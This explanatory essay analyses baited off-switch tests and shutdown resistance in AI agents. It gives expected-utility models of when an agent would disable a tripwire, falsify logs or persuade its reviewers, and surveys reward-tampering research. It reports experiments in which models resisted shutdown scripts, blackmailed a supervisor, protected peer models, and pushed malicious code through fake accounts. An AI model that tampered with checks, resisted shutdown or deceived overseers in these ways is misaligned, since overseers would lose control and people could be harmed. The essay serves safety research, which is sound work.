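The agent would benefit if the port were real. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) says an agent has an "intervention incentive" when it could get more utility by setting some fact at will, so by that definition the agent has an incentive to make the port real. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that this overstates an agent's incentives by including things it can't bring about. Under the stricter definition, the agent has a reason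 to control the trigger but not whether the port is real. It may still want to examine the port, but doing so can help only by informing its next act.

The record matters to the agent only if something it cares about depends on the record. An agent that cares only about the current run has no reason to falsify the record, but an agent that wants to be released does have a reason if developers release agents with clean records.

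Developers also have to draw the diagram's arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can imply the same probabilities but different incentives. Suppose that every use of the port produces both a log entry and a shutdown. Either the port's wiring causes both, or a monitor reads the log and then stops the run. Past runs would look the same in both cases. But in the second case the agent could prevent the shutdown by falsifying the log, and developers who assumed the first diagram would not think to protect the log.

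### What disabling the trigger is worth

Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* = 0.5 to the port being bait. Using the port with the trigger working is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to the agent. The agent's gain from disabling the trigger depends on what is behind the port if it is bait.

If even a bait port gives a real connection until the trigger ends the run, using a port with the trigger disabled is worth 100. Disabling the trigger is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces the total value by less than 50. Bostrom's bait port is fake, however, so an agent that disables the trigger and finds that the port connects to nothing goes back to its task. Disabling the trigger and trying the port is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, and disabling the trigger is worthwhile only if it reduces the total value by less than 5.

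| *p* | Best option with the trigger working | Value of disabling the trigger if bait is live | Value of disabling the trigger if bait is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 (use the port) | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 (use the port) | 50 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 (either) | 90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 10 (leave it alone) | 90 | 0.9 |

Until *p* reaches 0.9, a more suspicious agent has more reason to disable the trigger. Above 0.9, an agent facing a fake port gradually loses interest in both the port and the trigger. If the port is live, its interest in both stays the same, because disabling the trigger gets it a connection whether or not the port is bait. This is a good reason to put nothing behind the bait, even though a live connection would look more convincing.

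The downside of tampering may be the risk that it fails. Suppose an attempt to disable the trigger works with probability *s* and otherwise ends the run, perhaps because a second tripwire protects the first. If *p* is 0.95, the agent gets 10 by leaving everything alone. Attacking the trigger of a live port is worth 100*s*, so the agent tries if *s* is above 0.1. With a fake port, the attempt is worth 14.5*s*, so the agent tries only if *s* is above 0.69.

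### Where the agent could interfere

The trigger is the most obvious target. The agent could change the trigger's rule so that using the port no longer counts as a violation, or it could leave the rule intact and falsify the inputs so that they don't show the port being used. In both cases the log records no violation, just as when an agent ignores the port.

An empty log could therefore also mean that the agent disabled the trigger, not just that it was indifferent to the port or suspicious of it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents are misaligned and half of those try to use the port, but 20 of them disable the trigger first. The test then catches 80 agents instead of 100. Of the 920 that pass, 120 are misaligned, or 13% instead of 11%. The percentage hardly changes, but the extra 20 have shown that they can defeat a safety mechanism without anyone noticing. Developers could look for them by using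 the port themselves after each run to see whether the trigger still fires.

If the agent breaks the link between the trigger and the shutdown, the trigger still fires and may still write to the log. Developers who compare logged violations with shutdowns would then find a violation with no shutdown after it. To hide this, the agent would also have to falsify the log.

Interfering with the people who read the record corresponds to feedback tampering, because these people decide whether to release the agent or change the trigger. The agent might give them a false explanation of a real violation. If it persuades them to switch off the trigger, no technical check will detect the interference, because they will have made the change themselves.

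### When the agent writes its own record

If the agent supplies part of the record, say by reporting on its own conduct, it doesn't need to break into anything. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied an extreme case, in which a model's grade for its own work is its reward. (Wireheading is an older name for manipulating one's own reward. It comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves instead of seeking food.)

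The first proof gives conditions under which manipulation must win. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent can always earn 1 through manipulation, and honest work never earns more than *r* per step on average, where *r* is below 1. The agent then gives up an average of at least 1 − *r* per step by working honestly, however much weight it gives future rewards. If the best honest work earns 0.8 per step, for example, the agent gives up at least 0.2.

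Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. In one condition, a model's grade of its own work set its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external measure of quality set the reward. When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external rewards. Separating the grade from the reward narrowed the gap between grade and accuracy from about 0.92 to about 0.55 for summaries, and nearly eliminated it for tasks with clear right answers. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but, unlike Llama, kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can tamper and still do useful work.

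Training reinforced high grades, so these models could inflate them without planning to deceive anyone. The remaining inflation seems to be ordinary overconfidence. But Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it. The diagram of the port has the same path from the record to release. Developers should therefore keep a record that the agent can't write to, and check the agent's own account.

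The proof also assumes that manipulation is always available and never punished. A working trigger makes this false for the port, but only while the agent can't easily disable the trigger.

### Remedies for reward tampering

Developers could put the reward process out of the agent's reach, for instance with encryption. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this will keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that remove the agent's reason to tamper.

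In the oldest such design, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. An agent that values diamonds now therefore gains nothing by making itself value rocks later. But if it considers how changes to its reward function would affect its later behavior, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that function, including people trying to correct it. On the map, this agent avoids the user's correction and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always act on its current function, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the reward values, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

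Other designs make the agent learn what people want without being able to influence the answer:

| How the agent judges a plan | What it no longer has reason to do | What it may still have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes | Inflate its later rewards | Resist corrections |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Inflate its rewards or resist corrections | Falsify the function's inputs |
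| By what people really want, which it learns from their feedback | Steer the feedback toward an easier goal | Press people for more information |
| By the function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Steer the feedback toward an easier goal | Seek information about that function, and ignore actual corrections |
| By its beliefs about the world instead of raw sensor readings | Fool its own sensors | Protect its way of representing the world from changes |

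Designers can combine these approaches in an agent that judges plans by its beliefs and ignores later changes both to its reward function and to its way of representing the world. Such an agent has no reason for any of the tampering described here, but only under certain assumptions. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

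None of these designs by itself stops an agent from disabling the port's trigger. They protect the process that evaluates what happens in the agent's environment, but the trigger and the shutdown are part of that environment. An agent whose present reward function values a connection at 100 has no reason to fake a connection, but it still has a reason to disable the trigger, because the trigger is an obstacle to a real one.

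Ignoring later changes does help if designers extend the idea to shutdown, which is close to its original use in Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption. An agent that planned as though nothing would ever stop it would, like one under utility indifference, have no reason to disable the trigger or to maintain it.

Developers could also write the ban into the reward function, with a penalty of 200 for using the port whether or not the trigger detects it. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by disabling the trigger, because the penalty applies anyway. If the agent considers that this function may change, it may even protect the trigger, in case a future version of itself values a connection. It might keep protecting the trigger when the developers have a good reason to remove it.

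But an agent that has really adopted this penalty doesn't need to be tested. Developers run baited tests because training might produce an agent with some other goal. Everitt and colleagues set that possibility aside and assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers give it.

### Maximum reward as the bait

Contributors to AI safety forums have suggested since 2017 that reward tampering could serve as an off-switch. In one version, the AI's source code leaves its reward function open to change. Once the AI can rewrite itself, it would first give itself the maximum reward and then have nothing left to work for. In another, a cryptographic puzzle protects the reward function, so that only an AI above a certain level of ability can reach it. Proponents hope the AI will cooperate with this off-switch because it offers everything the AI wants. The design resembles a shutdown button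 behind a barrier, except that the AI wants the reward and shuts down as a side effect.

The agent probably wouldn't stop. If every action gives the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to work, but it has no reason to switch itself off either. Programs it started earlier may keep running. An agent that can rewrite its reward function may also be able to raise the maximum.

The agent may also have reason to guard its reward. Suppose the altered function gives a reward of 100 per step, and at each later step there is a 1% chance that people repair it, after which the agent gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the altered function is worth about 917, or 1,000 if nobody can ever repair it, so the agent would gain about 83 by stopping people from interfering. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are about 5,025 and 10,000. A patient agent could therefore nearly double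 its expected reward by keeping people away, which is a strong motive to disable or harm them.

Some forum contributors propose using one command to deliver the reward and shut the AI off. Suppose a patient agent earns a reward of 10 per step from its work, so that working forever is worth 1,000. A single reward of 1,500 followed by shutdown is better, so the agent takes it. But if the agent can separate the reward from the shutdown, it can collect the 1,500 and then go back to work for nearly 1,000 more. This gives it an incentive to disable the shutdown, so the designers again have to protect the mechanism from tampering. Capping the agent's total lifetime reward at 1,500 would remove this incentive, as long as the agent was certain that it had received the full amount.

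Wasted effort is harder to avoid here than with an ordinary prize, because the bait has to be better than anything else the agent could do. The agent with a discount of 0.9 values working forever at 100 and the altered reward function at 1,000, so it will spend a step trying to break in if its chance of success is more than about 1.1%. If designers make the bait ten times as attractive, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. They want bait that the agent doesn't think about until it is dangerously capable and can't resist after that, but an agent that plans ahead will think about the bait as soon as it knows the bait exists.

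In a more recent sketch, a tripwire changes the agent's rewards when it detects danger, making shutdown the most rewarding action. Critics replied that if the agent expects more reward after the change, it will cause the danger on purpose, and if it expects less, it will fool the tripwire. The proposer suggested that a strict rule against crossing the boundary would keep the agent from making this comparison. But an agent that can foresee the change has to place some value on what comes afterwards, or it can't plan near the boundary at all. The critics' argument seems right for agents that plan this well, but it is less of a problem for weaker systems, which people can simply turn off.

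Perhaps the most damaging objection is that this bait attracts only agents that care about reward. An agent that judges the future by its present goals sees no value in maximum reward if its task is left unfinished. Designing agents to judge the future this way is the best remedy for reward tampering, but it makes the bait useless. The bait also fails if an agent has any ambitious goal in the outside world. An agent that wanted a network connection to gain influence would ignore an offer of maximum reward followed by shutdown.

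### Do trained models seek reward?

There is a theoretical reason to expect some agents to tamper with the test. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that reinforcement learning fits an AI's motivations ever more closely to its reward function, until the AI exploits the function's errors. In its example, an AI that learns from human feedback kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback. If such an AI could easily set its own reward, it would have less reason to kidnap anyone, at least until somebody tried to take the reward away.

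The best direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. Observation alone can't measure this, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what they intend.

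The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, academic papers and other documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

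They compared two snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Much of the late model's honesty evidently depended on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

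Højmark and colleagues also measured choices of coding style, with no right or wrong option. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The trend was strong on short programming problems and on the task with the promise, but uneven on two other kinds of task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two other models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. One measure of this preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one of those models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

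These results cover one training run and mostly short tasks. They also don't show what a reward-seeking model ultimately values. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking models to include both those that value the grader's approval for its own sake and those that use it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. An offer of maximum reward followed by a halt might attract the first kind but would be worthless to the second. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

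Some models try to find out how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 snapshots searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behavior in current AIs as still somewhat incoherent. A model that looks for the answers would not necessarily set its reward to the maximum and stop.

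Models may recognize rewards used as bait, just as they may recognize a fake port. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, one model called it a trap and sided with the developers. Training such beliefs into the model was meant to avoid this, but Højmark and colleagues aren't sure it will work on models that can notice such changes to their beliefs.

Developers could use the same method to interpret a pass on the port test. They could train one copy of the agent to believe that graders reward leaving the port alone, and another to believe that graders reward getting online. If both copies leave the port alone, the agent's restraint probably doesn't depend on pleasing a grader. If only the first copy does, the original agent passed mostly because of what it thought the testers wanted.

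### Paying the agent to leave the trap alone

If an agent wants reward, developers could give it some. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when they are easy to satisfy, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. An AI that wants a high score could get one after every task, without the score affecting the version in use.

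Suppose the highest reward is 100 and the developers promise 99 for each task. Tampering with the trigger brings 100 if it works and 0 if the developers catch the agent. An agent that trusts them completely tampers only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it thinks there is only a 60% chance that they will keep their promise, it tampers when its chance of success is above about 59%. Without the promised reward, an agent that gets 10 for honest work tampers when that chance is above 10%.

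Redwood Research acknowledges that payment won't restrain an agent that is almost certain to succeed, or one whose goals are expensive to satisfy. Payment could even make the second kind behave worse. If an AI cares mostly about reward and slightly about gaining power, satisfying its desire for reward leaves it motivated mainly by power, although it would still have a payment to lose. The AI might also work less hard. Developers also have to find out what it wants, which may be the hardest part. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of cheap rewards, the model mostly denied having such preferences.

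Payment also changes what a baited test measures. An agent that receives 99 for good behavior will leave most bait alone, even if it would take the bait without the payment. To find out how the agent behaves without payment, developers would have to test it before they start paying it, or test copies that don't expect payment.

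## What have experiments with a reachable shutdown mechanism found?

Researchers first studied reachable off-switches with simple learning agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test maps, includes one where the direct path to the goal crosses a square that stops the agent half the time. A button elsewhere on the map disables that square. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on interruption explains why some learning algorithms lead an agent to use such a button and others don't.

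Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10, and a detour to the button lowers this to 8. An agent trained with SARSA counts the interruptions, so it learns to value the direct path at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and takes the detour. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, values each situation by the best action available there. If designers treat an interruption as overriding the agent's action, an agent trained with Q-learning still values the direct path at 10 and ignores the button.

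These agents have to experience interruptions before they can learn to avoid them, whereas a language model can read that a shutdown is coming and work out what it would lose.

### A script that interrupts a maths test

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The model had access to the script, and the researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems.

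OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instructions about it. When the researchers told the models to comply, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

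The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under its stricter measure, a model failed if it did anything other than run the command at once, even if it only tried to save its work first. Gemini complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction and 84% of the time when told to allow the shutdown. When the team made it clear that shutdown came before everything else, and that the way to comply was to keep running the command, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

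The DeepMind team concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions to follow. One of Schlatter's co-authors replied that the two groups largely agreed. Schlatter's group had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, only that they resisted shutdown to finish the task. The co-author added that in the original experiment, giving shutdown explicit priority had not stopped every model from resisting.

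Ambiguity and task completion are less like rivals than they look. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 10 to a model, and disobeying an instruction costs it *w*. The model resists if *w* is below 10. The task gives it a reason to resist, and the wording of the instruction affects *w*. A wish to survive would be a different kind of motive, because it would remain after the task was done. Two of the DeepMind team's variations help to separate these motives:

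| Change to the test | If the model wants to finish its task | If the model wants to survive | Result in the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown request comes after the task is finished | Resistance should disappear | Resistance should remain | No resistance |
| Clear instructions to comply, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | The warning should make no difference | The warning should increase resistance | No resistance |

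The results favor task completion as the explanation, at least for these models, but they don't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction might outweigh. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

People who accept these results still disagree about how reassuring they are. Some point out that the models inferred, without being told, that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, which is Russell's coffee example in practice. A specific instruction can suppress this reasoning in one situation, but developers can't write one for every situation in which an unwanted act would help a model finish its task. Others answer that a model that resists only to finish an assigned task is much easier to control than one with its own goals, because developers can tell it in plain English which instructions take priority. A useful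 test would be whether a general instruction, such as to respect what the user intends, prevents resistance without mentioning shutdown.

Test designers have to choose whether to explicitly forbid an agent to touch the off-switch. If they do, they learn whether it obeys that rule. If they leave the rule out, they learn more about what the agent would do unprompted, but an agent that edits the shutdown script may reasonably think it is doing its job.

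### Four reasons for caution

Thorstad doesn't dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons to doubt that Schlatter's results support his opponents' claim about catastrophes:

- Nothing in the experiment would have caused a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
- It is one study of one task.
- Resistance that survived an instruction to comply came largely from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. The results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.
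- The DeepMind team eliminated resistance with clearer instructions.

The first reason seems the strongest. The models had no evidence that carrying on would hurt anyone, so the experiment couldn't show whether such evidence would stop them. The third depends on the condition, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time before anyone told them to comply. The fourth helps only if the people who deploy an agent think to give the clear instruction.

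### Resistance through other people and for other models

The script test gives a model only a technical way to avoid shutdown. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

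This test can detect an incentive to manipulate people, which a test built around a script would miss. It also gives more support to self-preservation as an explanation. In a variant with no assigned goal and no conflict with the company except the threat of replacement, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, from poor reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the setup.

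A model may also interfere with another model's shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models running. They did this more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models might be copying the human instinct to protect others, or have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Neither self-preservation nor pursuit of the model's own task obviously explains this. Developers who use one AI to monitor and stop another would have to test the monitor too, since it could protect the other AI by failing to raise an alarm.

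### Shutdown requests to current models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the script tests. ShutdownMod, a method Biyani and colleagues published in October 2026, covers more recent ones. It cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop, and has the model under test continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked.

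Seven models faced 63,000 of these tests. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests using recordings from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; 3.6% of those using Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4% of those using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. These failures included postponing, refusing and simply carrying on.

In separate runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake orders to stop in files and query results that the agent read during its work. In those cases, the agent should have ignored the order. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

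| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, a model that obeys nearly every request to stop also tends to obey strangers. Fable 5 seems unwilling to stop in the middle column, but its results in the other two suggest that its response depended mostly on whether it could tell who was asking. A developer who saw only the middle column could easily mistake caution about fake instructions for resistance to shutdown.

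In SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but hadn't submitted it. When a separate model sorted the reasons given, it found that agents cited putting the task first in 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the set of recordings, and being nearly finished in another 5% to 14%. These are only stated reasons, and the agents gave none in half of the SWE-bench failures.

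Five of the six requests ordered the agent to stop. The sixth only announced that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes, yet in the main tests it produced the fewest failures in all three sets. This is what one would expect if unfinished work is the main motive, because cancellation makes the work worthless. (In the runs without a signature check, an emergency order from a human overseer did better still.)

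Some results also remain ambiguous. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately, Kimi treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In SWE-chat, nearly a fifth of the failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake.

Biyani and colleagues stress that their method tests whether a model complies with a shutdown request, and can't detect attempts to prevent one. A model that talked its operator out of sending a request would get a perfect score. They recommend putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, as Schlatter's group did, to give models a chance to tamper with it. Biyani and colleagues' tests also give the model its goal in the prompt, so they don't show how it would behave if it had acquired a different goal in training.

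That second gap may matter because training can change a model's response to shutdown in ways nobody intended. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for training data that looks ordinary but produces an unrelated behavior. They targeted eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown, and found 6,575 suitable datasets in total. Machine learning researchers who tried to predict a dataset's side effect were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passed a shutdown test will still pass after further training, even on data unrelated to shutdown.

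### Web pages that stop malicious agents

Defenders could also use the weakness that the fake orders in ShutdownMod exploit. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, planted text on web pages to stop malicious agents. Human visitors can't see the text, but agents read it with the rest of the page. It is meant to make an agent recognize that its task is harmful and refuse to continue.

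The AutoGuard system uses one language model to write candidate warnings and another to judge whether an attacking agent refuses. It tries the successful warnings against many combinations of model and attack, and keeps the one that works best overall. The agents had three tasks: collecting personal information from a university site, writing divisive comments on a news site, and looking for security flaws in a third site. Each agent received instructions designed to get around its safety training.

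| Text on the page | Agent completed the harmful task | Agent explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13% |
| A fake system message telling it to refuse | 73% | 21% |
| A legal warning | 71% | 22% |
| AutoGuard's text | 9% | 81% |

The text even worked on a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusal training removed. With the text present, that model never succeeded at collecting personal information or finding security flaws, and its success at writing divisive comments fell from 86% to 23%. Lee and Park conclude that the text doesn't rely entirely on a model's safety training and also works as an ordinary conditional instruction.

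The kill switch seriously impairs legitimate agents. When the researchers added its text to sites in WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1% to 4.4%. A gentler version avoided this drop, but agents refused harmful tasks over 10% less often. An attacker can also have a second model remove suspicious text before the agent reads the page. With this filter, the attack worked in 79% of attempts to collect personal information and 84% of attempts to write divisive comments, though each page took about three times as long to process and cost 32% more.

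Lee and Park also tried disguising the useful content as an attack, so that the filter would delete it. This reduced successful collection of personal information to 8%. Agents could still write divisive comments, but these were unrelated to the article, which the filter had deleted.

An agent can't choose to reach or avoid this kind of off-switch, because reading the page is enough to trigger it. The study therefore measures whether the planted text can override the attacker's instructions, and can't detect any of the three incentives in the agent. The person running the agent, rather than the agent, has a motive to tamper, and the filter gives them a way to do so. The result also makes refusal in a baited test harder to interpret, because the text of a page or file may have persuaded the agent to stop, whatever it thinks about being shut down.

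### How suspicion of a test changes the result

A model that suspects a trap may avoid it, as the agent in the port example does when *p* is high. In the script test, suspicion sometimes had the opposite effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply. After being warned to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. One of the DeepMind researchers compared the model to someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game early. That person might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

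The port example needs a second probability to include this. Suppose an agent with acceptable aims thinks that a real, unauthorized connection would be harmful and values it at −50, but values solving an exercise in which using the port is the intended solution at 20. Leaving the port alone is worth 10. If *s* is the probability that the whole situation is an exercise, and there is no trap,

EU(use the port) = *s* × 20 + (1 − *s*) × (−50) = 70*s* − 50

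The agent uses the port when *s* is above about 0.86. Developers would then see a forbidden connection attempt from an agent that would have left the port alone if it had thought the consequences were real. Suspicion can therefore make a bad agent pass the test or a good agent fail it.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why developers shouldn't excuse every failure in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave the company's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to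 pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought its targets were simulated. They replayed the incident without internet access. Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

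If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed everything was simulated, this evidence should have made attacks rarer, as a lower *s* does in the port example. When asked after about four edits, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

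Of the other six models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause real harm. When models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues think the results support the idea that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

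This wasn't a shutdown test, so it can't show whether Mythos 5 would protect or seek an off-switch. But it fits the same explanation as the script experiments, that a model absorbed in a difficult task gives too little weight to the limits on it. It also weakens the idea that clearer information is always enough. However, the replays were simulations, and a model may have noticed this without mentioning it when asked about the maintainer. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

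They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said the same about real people. If the developers in the port example find that an agent used the port because "this is only a test", they should at least check whether it can tell a test from reality.

Good behavior can also be hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues never saw Opus 5.5 attack in the replays, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested for alignment, a suspicion that generally leads models not to attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

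Models' awareness that they are being tested appears to be increasing. Anthropic had an investigator look for signs of this awareness using tools that read a model's internal states, and counted the test transcripts in which the awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes shares of 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, developers can't tell how much to discount a passing result. They could get one by changing a model's beliefs about whether it is being tested and measuring how its behavior changes, much as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

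Developers can also try to make shutdown tests look more like real work. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test. With the shutdown exchange included, the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The recorded developer conversations averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The shutdown request accounted for much of that 0.79, because the same conversations averaged only 0.43 before it appeared. The judge models gave lower scores when the request came late in a conversation than when it came early, perhaps because more ordinary work preceded it.
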